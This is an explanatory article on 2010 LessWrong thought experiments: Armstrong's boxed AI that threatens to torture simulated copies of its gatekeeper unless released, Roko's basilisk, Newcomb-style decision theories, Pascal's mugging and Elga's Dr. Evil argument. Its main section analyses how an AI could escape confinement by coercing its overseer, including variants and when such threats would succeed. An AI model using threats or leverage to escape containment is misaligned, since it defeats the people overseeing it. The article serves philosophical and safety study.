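# Coercion through simulated copies: the LessWrong thought experiments of 2010

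## The forum, the year and the ideas the threats rely on

A simulation threat is a threat to harm simulated people, or to harm the person threatened if that person turns out to be simulated. Writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, discussed several such threats in 2010, and two became well known. In February, Stuart Armstrong, a regular contributor, told a story in which an AI confined to a computer tries to get out by threatening to torture simulated copies of the man guarding it. In July, a user named Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done enough to help create it. This argument later became known as Roko's basilisk.

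Both cases were arguments about what a rational person should do when facing such a threat, and neither involved a working system. They relied on ideas from decision theory and the philosophy of mind that were familiar to regular readers of the forum but to almost nobody else.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after writing for some years on an older blog, Overcoming Bias. Users posted essays, and readers voted them up or down and argued in the comments. Besides AI, posts in February 2010 covered Bayesian statistics, procrastination, whether making decisions tires people out, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that someone can later revive them). Armstrong's story has more votes than anything else from that month.

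Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small charity he had helped found in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI wanted to ensure that machines smarter than people would be safe, and it spent a surprisingly large share of its effort on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed SIAI in February 2011, its visiting fellows' work included formalizing and revising one of the decision theories described below.

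Yudkowsky's reason was roughly that if an AI's builders do not fully understand the rule by which it makes choices, its behavior may turn out erratic or hard to model, whatever goals they meant to give it. He also thought the standard academic rule went wrong whenever other agents could predict what you would do, which could be common among programs able to read one another's source code. Some forum members were unconvinced. They thought the basics were simple enough (maximize expected utility), that the hard part was doing so efficiently, and that the interest in exotic corner cases came mostly from Yudkowsky.

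### Newcomb's problem

The best known of these corner cases is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You sit in front of two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

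| | The predictor expected you to take one box | The predictor expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular theory among working decision theorists, you choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. Let *q* be your probability that it contains the million. Taking only the closed box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. If the predictor is as good as everyone supposes, that person gets $1,000, while people who take only the closed box get a million.

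*Newcomb's Paradox* (2012), a post on a personal blog, defends the causal side. It argues that someone who wanted the million should have spent his life writing blog posts about how he would take only one box, fooled the predictor, and then taken both. Since he didn't, he might as well take the extra thousand now. The post also argues that if the predictor can't be fooled, because it has simulated every atom in the universe, then the matter is already settled and it is a mistake to keep talking about what you should *choose*.

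The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the same version, in which the predictor works by simulating you, and drew a different conclusion. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* he granted that it is mysterious how your free will could influence the output of the predictor's simulation, but he found it no more mysterious than how your free will could influence the output of your own brain. A commenter objected that this answer assumes that prediction requires a complete emulation of the person, and doubted that it does. The objection seems right, since people predict one another without running copies. It matters for the threats of 2010 because the question of whether you are the copy arises only if the predictor contains one.

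Armstrong saw Newcomb's problem and extortion as the same situation. In *The Blackmail Equation*, a post of March 2010, he described the predictor, which LessWrong writers call Omega, as having a policy of leaving the closed box empty if you take both boxes and filling it if you take only that one. You can't usefully counter with a policy of your own, such as declaring that you will take both boxes if Omega adopts that rule. You have to accept the rule as a fact and then choose. A blackmailer tries to put the victim in this position, where the threat is already fixed and the victim can only decide whether to pay.

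### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each decide, without seeing the other's move, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get $10 if they both cooperate and $1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will reason the same way and make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each.

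A follower of CDT defects anyway. If my copy cooperates, I get $15 by defecting and only $10 by cooperating. If my copy defects, I get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more in both cases. My copy reasons identically, so we both defect and get $1 each. But this argument treats my copy's move as independent of mine because neither causes the other, and so it relies on a $15 prize that neither of us can ever get.

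### Evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is CDT's traditional rival. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion later posted to LessWrong, a follower of EDT chooses the action for which things go best conditional on choosing it. If Newcomb's predictor is right with probability *p*, the expected value of taking one box is *p* × $1,000,000 and that of taking both is (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better when *p* exceeds 0.5005. A follower of EDT also cooperates with the copy. The usual objection is that EDT recommends actions that are evidence of a good outcome even when they do nothing to cause it. If a gene caused both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, EDT would seem to recommend not smoking, although abstaining would not change whether a person had the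 gene.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would win in Newcomb's problem without that flaw. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere someone runs or predicts it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on that output, so you choose one box and find the million. Against your copy, you choose to cooperate because that sets the choice for both of you, and you get $10. Cooperating with a player who is not a copy requires that you both run TDT and know this about each other.

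Yudkowsky discussed TDT on the forum well before he wrote it up in 2010. In 2009 Wei Dai, a cryptographer, got tired of waiting for the write-up and combined ideas from the forum with some of his own into what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You know your own source code, S. You receive a string X that contains all your memories and sensory data, and you must decide what string Y to output. The answer "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

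TDT and UDT give different answers to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and tells you that it came up tails. It asks you for $100, and adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. An agent running TDT takes the result of the toss into account, sees nothing to gain from paying, and refuses. An agent running UDT instead asks what it would have precommitted to before making any observations, meaning what it would have bound itself to do, even if doing it later left it worse off. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. So the UDT agent pays, even though it knows it has lost the toss.

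Willingness to accept a loss now for the sake of a policy could make an agent refuse to give in to threats, but it could also make the agent carry out a punishment that no longer does it any good. Nobody could settle such questions by looking up the theory in early 2010, because the theories were still drafts. Two days after Armstrong's story appeared, the philosopher Gary Drescher posted a problem for TDT. Later that month Wei Dai posted a fix to UDT, under which the agent picks its whole mapping from observations to actions in a single choice.

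### Unfriendly AI, CEV and simulated minds

LessWrong writers used the term "Friendly AI" (FAI) for a superintelligent AI that people could trust to promote good ends without supervision. Any superintelligent AI that failed this standard was unfriendly, whether or not it was hostile to anyone. The stock example was the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

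Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He defined the goal this way to leave room for moral progress, so that the builders would not fix the opinions of their own time into a machine forever. Roko's argument was about an AI with this goal, which was supposed to make it benevolent.

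Armstrong's threat also works only if a simulated person can suffer, as does any version of Roko's in which the AI punishes people who have already died. This assumes that a mind depends on the right pattern of computation, and that silicon could carry the pattern as well as neurons do. Many on the forum accepted this, but it is an assumption. Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation raises a similar issue. When a reader asked Aaronson under his post *Does it come with a 14-Gyr warranty?* whether that argument presupposes that simulated conscious beings really are conscious, he agreed that it does. He added that it also presupposes that you should count the simulated and the unsimulated as beings you might equally well be.

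Some LessWrong commenters rejected the assumption that simulated people would be conscious. One compared running a simulation to watching a rented film, saying that the computer decodes and displays a story that already exists and brings nobody to life. Another asked, in reply to Armstrong's story, how the AI proposed to build pain out of algorithms and bytes. In the LessWrong thread *consciousness of simulations and uploads a reductio*, commenters argued about where the consciousness would be if a person simulated a brain by hand on paper. The sceptical intuition is that it would surely not be in the paper. A defender of simulated minds answered that the puzzle comes from the mental picture. If the scene were sped up until you could talk with the simulated person, the person doing the simulating would become invisible, living through billions of years for every simulated nanosecond. That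 reply weakens the intuition against simulated minds but does not show that such minds exist. If the sceptics are right, the boxed AI's copies cannot suffer, and a guard who notices that he is conscious can be sure he is not one of them.

### Dates

- 2004: The philosopher Adam Elga publishes *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), about a villain who learns that someone has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders.
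- October to December 2007: Rolf Nelson, on his blog, proposes deterring a rogue AI by leading it to suspect that it is in a simulation whose controller will punish it for harming people. On 29 December, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he notes that Elga had described a similar approach with humans in place of AIs.
- 2009: Wei Dai posts the proposal that becomes UDT.
- 2 February 2010: Armstrong posts the story of the boxed AI.
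- 10 March 2010: Armstrong posts *The Blackmail Equation*, his account of a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a recent SIAI workshop on decision theory. Another participant reports that he enjoyed the workshop and came out more confused than he went in.
- 23 July 2010: Roko posts his argument. Yudkowsky deletes the post soon afterwards and bans discussion of it.
- 9 December 2010: The dispute starts up again in a thread about careers in research. A comment there links to *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post whose author asks readers to discuss blackmail by itself and leave powerful AIs out of it.

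### The parts of a simulation threat

The threats differ in their details, but they draw on the same five parts:

- Harm. Someone has to suffer if the victim refuses. When that someone is a simulated copy, the victim has a reason to care even if he is certain that he is the original, the existing person whose experiences the copy shares.
- Identity. If the victim cannot tell whether he is the original or a copy, the harm may be about to fall on him.
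- Commitment. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out costs the threatener something and usually gains it nothing, so the victim needs a reason to believe it would go ahead.
- Refusal. A victim can have a settled disposition to reject threats whatever the cost in the single case, and a threatener that knows this has less to gain by making one.
- Prediction. Each side acts on a forecast of what the other will do. In Roko's case the forecasts have to do all the work, because the AI does not exist yet and the two sides never exchange a word.

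## The boxed AI's threat to its gatekeeper's copies

Armstrong's story, "The AI in a box boxes you", is less than a page long. Dave, the gatekeeper, sits at a crude terminal with green text on black. The AI has already failed twice to talk him into releasing it, first in a three-second exchange about the weather and then in a twenty-second attempt. Dave is about to go for a snack when it sends three more messages.

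In the first, it tells him that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. (Subjective years are years as the copies experience them. A fast enough computer could get through them in much less time by Dave's clock.)

In the second, the AI says it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and then replicate everything he has experienced since. Each copy will face the same decision, and the AI will torture only those that decide not to let it out.

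The third message is a question: how certain is Dave that he is really outside the box right now?

### Concern for the copies and fear of being one

The first message is a complete threat by itself. Dave has no particular reason yet to think he is a copy, so if he gives in, it is because he cares what happens to a few million other people very like him. A gatekeeper who didn't care about simulated people, or who thought they couldn't feel anything, could ignore the threat.

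The third message gives Dave a reason to fear for himself, even if he cares about nobody else. The threat works only if he thinks he might be a copy, and how likely he should think that is is a separate and difficult question.

The AI's second message is meant to give the copies the same last five minutes as Dave, including the threat. Otherwise a copy might find itself in a torture chamber with no terminal, and Dave could rule out being one by looking around the room. The number of victims doesn't change, because the copies are perfect and will all refuse if Dave does, so the AI will torture all of them as before. One commenter concluded that no copies existed yet, and that he therefore couldn't be one, because the AI had used the future tense and was still waiting for an answer. But a copy would read the same sentence and feel just as sure.

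The commenter wedrifid distinguished between the two motives, answering "Don't care" to each of the first two messages and giving a different answer, involving thermite, to the third.

Other readers confused the threat to the gatekeeper's copies with the claim that the gatekeeper is probably one of them. In one exchange, a commenter argued that since you can't tell which instance you are, you should expect to be tortured if you refuse. The reply was that it would be wrong to put the wellbeing of one's copies above the rest of the world, and that one could simply turn the machine off. That is a reasonable answer to a plea on behalf of the copies, but not to the claim that you are probably a copy yourself, since a copy has no machine to turn off.

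When the story reached the press, it no longer included concern for the copies. In BetaNews' *AI to humanity* (2015), the AI might convince you that you are one of its "essentially infinite" simulations and will spend eternity in agony unless you open the box. BetaNews also wrongly credited the scenario to Yudkowsky, perhaps because he had run a role-playing exercise in which he played a boxed AI over text chat and persuaded at least two sceptics to release him.

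Wei Dai suggested that the AI could claim to have run the copies already, and to have tortured them or not depending on what they chose, so that switching it off would prevent nothing. Dave could then more easily fear that he is a copy, because the copies no longer lie in the future. But if he follows CDT and is sure he is the original, the change weakens his concern for them, because what happened to them is in the past, like the filling of Newcomb's closed box. If he follows TDT, he would still count their suffering, because his choice and theirs come from the same decision procedure.

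### A billion years of torture

Suppose Dave is certain that he is the original and cares about the copies as much as he cares about anyone. At the low figure of one million copies, a thousand years of torture each adds up to a billion years. He has to weigh this against the harm of releasing a hostile AI.

For a rough comparison, suppose that a hostile AI would kill everyone on Earth, and that this means 7 billion people losing 40 years of life each, or 280 billion years in total. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *q* the probability that releasing the AI kills everyone, and *k* the number of lost years of ordinary life that are as bad as one year of torture. Then concern for the copies favors release if

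*p* × *k* × 1 billion > *q* × 280 billion,

which means that *k* has to be greater than 280 × *q* / *p*.

| Probability that the threat is real | Probability that release kills everyone | Lost years of life that one year of torture must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 28,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 280,000,000 |

Someone could reasonably think a year of torture is worse than losing 28 years of ordinary life, so the threat has some force if it is certainly real and the AI is probably harmless, but it quickly loses that force as it becomes less credible.

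The table also leaves out at least two things that favor refusing, one of which is the effect on future people. A commenter argued that keeping this AI boxed preserves some chance of building a Friendly AI, and that the good such an AI could do with a whole galaxy outweighs any harm that computers on Earth could do. Counting future people this way makes the 280 billion far larger.

The other is what the AI would do once it was free. The formula assumes that releasing it prevents the torture, but an AI willing to make this threat might torture people anyway, with much better hardware. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a free AI would torture a thousand times as many copies for the same thousand years each. The expected torture after release is then ten billion years, ten times what Dave was trying to prevent.

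Another commenter said that to the extent the copies are a moral burden, "they also get a vote." If Dave would accept torture to save the world, so would his copies, since they have his values, and they would want him to refuse. This is a good point if Dave would in fact accept it, but few people can know whether they would accept a thousand years of torture.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI chose the number of copies, and it could have typed "several trillion" just as easily. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) had already taken this to an extreme. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

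The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 3s. The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has one more arrow.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that maximizes expected value multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so a large enough harm may outweigh its low probability. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that assigns probabilities by something like Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's starting probability. If the claim that the stranger has magic powers takes 1,000 bits to express, its probability is roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. Specifying the number of victims might take another 100 bits, which divides the probability by about 10³⁰. But the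 number of victims is so large that dividing it by 10³³¹ makes no noticeable difference, so the agent pays.

An AI that paid one stranger would also pay the next, and its choices would depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI would lack this instinct unless somebody built it in, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory rule for doing so.

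The chance that refusing would save the simulated people cancels the chance that it would kill them only if the stranger's threat is no evidence of what he will do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that it is evidence, because people keep their word more often than chance. Another objected that this is a poor guide to someone who opens a conversation with an outrageous claim in order to get money. Both seem right, but with numbers this large, even very slight evidence is enough to matter.

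The economist Robin Hanson proposed what the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of a huge number of others, so the probability that you are one of them should shrink as that number grows. Yudkowsky objected that this might penalize such claims even when the evidence made it rational to take them seriously. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from 2015, suggests ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but concedes that the choice of threshold remains a little arbitrary. Philosophers are still writing about the problem. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise the victim to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger tries to get a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic.

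Armstrong's story resembles Pascal's mugging, and at least two commenters dismissed it as another example. In both cases the threatener picks the number of simulated victims and the person threatened can't check it. But the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that the term requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, and that people sometimes misapply it to high stakes alone. If Dave has good reason to believe the AI, the probability isn't small. Dave also stands to lose far more by giving in than Yudkowsky's victim, who loses only five dollars. The threat becomes a mugging if Dave doubts it and the AI responds by raising the number of copies until his doubts no longer matter.

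### Could the AI do it, and could Dave tell?

Many commenters disputed the facts of the story. One doubted that an early AI, still confined, would have enough computing power to run a person millions of times over at high speed. If Dave leaves the machine on for an hour, it has to fit a billion years of experience into that hour, which takes about nine trillion times the computing power needed to run one brain in real time. A commenter thought that Dave had to release the AI if it could finish before he shut it down, and that otherwise the threat was bogus.

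Making Dave afraid for himself could take much less computation. Replaying five minutes for a million copies takes less than ten years of simulated experience. The AI would still have to torture the copies that refused, but the prospect of a single day of torture might be enough to frighten most people, and a day for each of a million copies is under three thousand years.

One commenter suggested that the AI could also bind itself to torture Dave's copies later, if it ever escaped by some other route and had more hardware. This avoids the limits of its current hardware, but Dave has to believe that the AI will escape without him and still carry out its old threat afterward. Another commenter compared this to a young Stalin promising not to torture your family in the future if you support his early rise to power.

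A further doubt was that an AI clever enough to simulate millions of people could probably escape on its own, so its need for Dave suggests that it is bluffing. This is perhaps only weak evidence, because a machine could have enormous computing power and still have no way to act on the world except through a person.

Commenters asked how the AI could learn enough to copy Dave's mind from a little typing at a terminal. One compared this to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes, and another thought the AI would need molecular-level access to his brain.

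Conversation does carry a lot of information about a person. Mindplex's *AI could already reproduce your personality and behavior* reports on a study in which researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built an AI agent to imitate each of them. The agents then took the same tests as the people and reached 85% similarity. But Dave's longest conversation with the AI had lasted twenty seconds. Predicting how someone will answer a test is also much easier than reproducing what it is like to be that person. For instance, the generative agents in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* consist of ChatGPT with extra code for remembering and planning. So the objection still looks strong against perfect copies.

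The copies' inaccuracy is a weaker objection to the threat as a whole. If Dave cares about simulated people in general, their resemblance to him doesn't matter, because a badly made copy may suffer as much as a good one. A commenter also pointed out that inaccuracy doesn't fully protect Dave from the fear of being simulated. He can't compare his memories with those of a man outside the box, so for all he knows he is a simulated person whose memories the AI made up, and not a copy of anyone.

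A harder problem for the AI is that Dave sees only text, so he cannot tell whether it is torturing a million copies or lying, which would take far less computation. The AI could offer a proof, but one commenter argued that the smarter the AI is, the more likely a convincing proof is to be a trick. Another noticed that a human could make the same threat by promising to imagine someone's whole life in detail, up to the present, and then imagine them being tortured unless they handed over $100. Nobody would pay, because nobody believes that a human imagination can produce a second person who suffers, and Dave needs some reason to believe that the AI can.

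The absence of torture doesn't show Dave that he is outside the box, though a few commenters thought it would. One reasoned that if he were in the box, the AI would already be torturing him, since that is the quickest way to make him give in. But the AI gains nothing by making a copy give in, because it needs the Dave outside to act. Also, under the terms of the second message, the copies' experiences match the original's until they choose, so a copy wouldn't be in pain yet.

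### What changes if the AI is trustworthy

Armstrong later added a line to his story asking readers to also consider the case where Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. This followed a LessWrong habit of imagining the "least convenient possible world", in which the loophole you have found in a thought experiment doesn't exist. One commenter complained that many of the replies tried to avoid that world. Another thought that a story with such large assumptions perhaps deserved to have them challenged.

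If "trustworthy" means honest, the edit answers most of the factual objections. Limited hardware, the text terminal and the ease of lying were all reasons to think the AI's statements were false. Dave no longer needs to verify anything, and *p* rises towards 1.

It doesn't rise all the way, since an honest AI may sincerely but wrongly believe that its copies are conscious. The AI also hasn't promised Dave anything good. It has said that it will torture the copies that refuse, but not what it will do with the copies that agree, and a commenter noted that it might simply stop running them. Nor has it told Dave that he is in the box. Its third message is a question, which a perfectly honest AI can ask without asserting anything.

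Honesty also makes release look more dangerous. If Dave knows that the AI always tells the truth, a well-meaning AI could just promise to behave well after its release. A commenter inferred from this that an honest AI that resorts to threats isn't friendly, which seems right, at least as a strong presumption. The edit therefore raises *q* along with *p*, which puts Dave near the row in the table above where a year of torture has to outweigh 280 lost years of life, before he counts future generations.

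"Trustworthy" could also mean that Dave can rely on the AI's goals. In that case, he might be right to release it whatever it says. One commenter suggested that a friendly AI might make the threat only because it knew the threat would work, so it would never have to torture anyone. But if "trustworthy" has this meaning, little of the original problem remains, because Dave has a good reason to open the box that has nothing to do with copies.

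### Torture whatever the copies choose, and rewards

One commenter proposed what he called a nastier version. If Dave refuses, the AI will create several million simulated beings, put each through a conversation like this one, and torture them all regardless of what they say. The beings needn't resemble Dave and could even be Ewoks or smurfs.

The commenter argued that the threat still works on a follower of EDT, even though a simulated being now gains nothing by agreeing. The simulated beings exist only if the person outside refused. If you refuse, then that person has refused, whether you are that person or a simulation. There are then millions of simulated beings and one real person, so you are almost certainly about to be tortured. If you agree, you may be the person outside, in which case no simulations will ever exist and you are safe. Agreeing is therefore better news, although it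 can't rescue anyone who is already simulated.

I think the argument is much stronger for exact copies, although the commenter thought the threat more serious because the AI didn't need to know anything about its victim. If the simulated beings choose exactly as the person outside does, agreeing shows that the person outside agreed and that there are no simulations. If they are all different, agreeing shows very little. Suppose the person outside is equally likely to agree or refuse, and half of a million simulated beings would agree. On a simple head count, 500,000 simulated beings agree for every person outside who does.

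A follower of causal decision theory who knows he is outside the simulation has the same reason to give in as before, because refusing still causes millions of copies to be tortured.

Other commenters wondered what would happen if the AI offered rewards. In one version, the AI has already simulated the gatekeeper ten million times. Simulations that press "release" get a volcano lair, and those that press "destroy" get tortured for the few subjective days before the thermite reaches the hardware. If the torture is removed and only the lair remains, concern for the copies has much less force, because refusing harms nobody. Some copies miss out on a pleasant life, but many people see no wrong in that. The appeal to self-interest is almost unchanged. If Dave thinks he is probably a copy, he can expect to gain a great deal by pressing "release", and a copy's button wouldn't free the AI.

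A commenter suggested that Dave counter the threat by committing to reward copies of himself that refuse. If he ever builds a superintelligent AI of his own, he will have it use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him in this same situation, and every copy that refuses will get a surprise party followed by a blissful existence. The rewarded copies would far outnumber any that a boxed AI could punish, so someone who refuses without knowing which he is should expect the party. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't reassure people who think suffering matters far more than happiness. The plan also relies on Dave building that AI and keeping his word, and it addresses only his fear for himself, since the boxed AI could still torture its million copies.

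## Whether you should believe that you are the copy

In its last message, the AI asked Dave how certain he was that he was outside the box. Adam Elga had already discussed a very similar question in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. If Elga's answer is right and Dave believes the AI, Dave should be almost certain that he is a copy.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) that doesn't address him by name. It says that the PDF has just created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. If Dup tries within ten minutes to deactivate the battlestation and surrender, the PDF will treat him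 well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

Elga thinks Dr. Evil would be mistaken to remain certain that he is Dr. Evil and carry on with his plan, even though the PDF can't reach him and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. On the view Elga rejects, Dup would be just as certain, and it would simply be bad luck that he was wrong. But whoever is reading the letter knows that two people are in exactly his state of mind. Both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and for one of them those memories are misleading, so he can't tell from his memories which of the two he is.

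Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he should not conclude from this that it is 1:00, because he knows that he would remember none at 2:00 either.

Elga states his indifference principle in terms of centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart. The principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief.

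Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat, in some quite different world, as that you are living your ordinary life, which Elga calls absurd. He accepts that you can dismiss the idea that everything around you is an illusion, even if you can't disprove it. But you can't dismiss in the same way the possibility that you are one of several people who you believe exist and have your experiences. He borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats".

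### Al, the coin and the coma

So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is. To show that he should be exactly 50% confident of being Dup, Elga describes experiments on a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga then has the researchers toss a coin during the night that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al whatever the result.

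When Al wakes up, he could be in any of four situations. Let *a* be his credence that he is Al. He should be 10% confident of heads, and finding out that he is Al shouldn't change that, because the coin had no effect on the duplication. His credences are therefore:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.1 × *a* | 0.9 × *a* |
| He is the duplicate | 0.1 × (1 − *a*) | 0.9 × (1 − *a*) |

In the last version, only one of them wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga argues that he should still be 10% confident of heads, because someone was going to wake up in just this state however the coin landed. This means that

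0.1 × *a* / (0.1 × *a* + 0.9 × (1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* is 0.5.

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is Dup, and that he ought to surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Elga admits that he is "not entirely comfortable" with this. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences, and planning to torture them if they surrendered. The PDF could then have made thousands of its own, and Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on this kind of "brain race".

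### Dave among three million copies

If *N* copies have experiences that match the original's, then under the indifference principle each of the *N* + 1 people should have a credence of 1/(*N* + 1) that he is the original. For Dr. Evil, *N* is 1. Armstrong's AI spoke of several million copies. If *N* is 3 million, Dave's credence that he is outside the box should be 1 in 3,000,001, or about 0.00003%.

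That figure assumes that the copies exist. Dr. Evil could rely on the PDF's honesty, but Dave may have only the AI's word that they do, and the indifference principle doesn't settle how he should allow for the chance that the AI is lying.

Philosophers have argued about a similar question in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, since she was going to wake up either way. "Thirders", including Elga, answer 1/3. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that the indifference principle implies that the two awakenings after tails deserve equal credence, but not that all three possible awakenings do.

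A halfer Dave would reason that someone was going to read the AI's message at the terminal whether or not there were any copies, so the fact that he is reading it is no evidence for them. If *p* is his credence in the AI's claim, his credence that he is outside the box is 1 − *p* + *p*/(*N* + 1). A thirder Dave takes his experience as evidence for the possibility in which more people have it, which gives 1/(1 + *pN*). In both cases *p* is the credence he would have before asking which Dave he might be. With 3 million copies, the two answers are very different:

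| Credence in the AI's claim | Credence of being outside, for a halfer | Credence of being outside, for a thirder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.003% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 25% |

The thirder is open to a selfish version of Pascal's mugging, because the AI can overcome his doubts by claiming to have made more copies. The halfer's credence that he is a copy can never exceed his credence in the AI's claim. But *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with the halfer's rule. Suppose the experimenters always wake Sleeping Beauty on Monday and don't toss the coin until that night. If she is the simplest kind of halfer and learns that it is Monday, she has to be more than 50% confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads.

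If Dave knows that the AI is honest, as in Armstrong's later addition to the story, *p* is close to 1 and this disagreement hardly matters. He can then resist the conclusion only by rejecting the indifference principle.

### Is the argument from the coma circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object to Elga's claim that Al neither gains nor loses information about the coin during the coma. They argue that he loses the information that he is Al and gains the information that his identity now depends on how the coin landed.

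Suppose Al would be 90% confident of being Al if both of them woke up. Setting *a* to 0.9 in the formula above gives a credence in heads of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, when only one of them wakes. This may be odd, but it isn't inconsistent. Al's credence in heads stays at 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either person, which is what Elga was trying to prove.

The objection challenges Elga's argument more than his conclusion. Azhar and colleagues consider equal credence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favor one possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. They deny only that Elga has derived the principle of equal credence. Elga answered by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the 10% as a premise because it seems right in itself. Azhar and colleagues agreed about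 the logic but said the premise didn't seem right in itself to them.

I think the premise has some support that doesn't assume equal credence. If the researchers run the coma experiment 100 times, exactly one person wakes up each time, and the coin lands heads in about 10 of the runs. Under Elga's rule, the people who wake are all 10% confident of heads, which matches how often it happens. If they instead start out 90% confident of being Al, they all wake 50% confident of heads and are badly calibrated as a group. Al could still say that he cares only about the accuracy of his own beliefs, not the duplicates'. The experiment can't refute him, but he is then using a rule that he knows would mislead most people in his position.

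Builes makes a related argument in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. Suppose you know that exactly one of two people with your evidence is about to be tortured, and you are confident that it is the other one. The other person has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so he is confident that it is you. You both know this, and neither of you can give a reason to prefer your own view. If each of you instead thinks you have a 50% chance of being the one tortured, you don't disagree.

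### Ignorance without a number

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette spin involves risk, because we have good reasons for giving each number a particular probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because we aren't in a position to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks that which duplicate you are is uncertain in the same way, and that ignorance alone can't justify a credence of exactly 50% for you to base decisions on.

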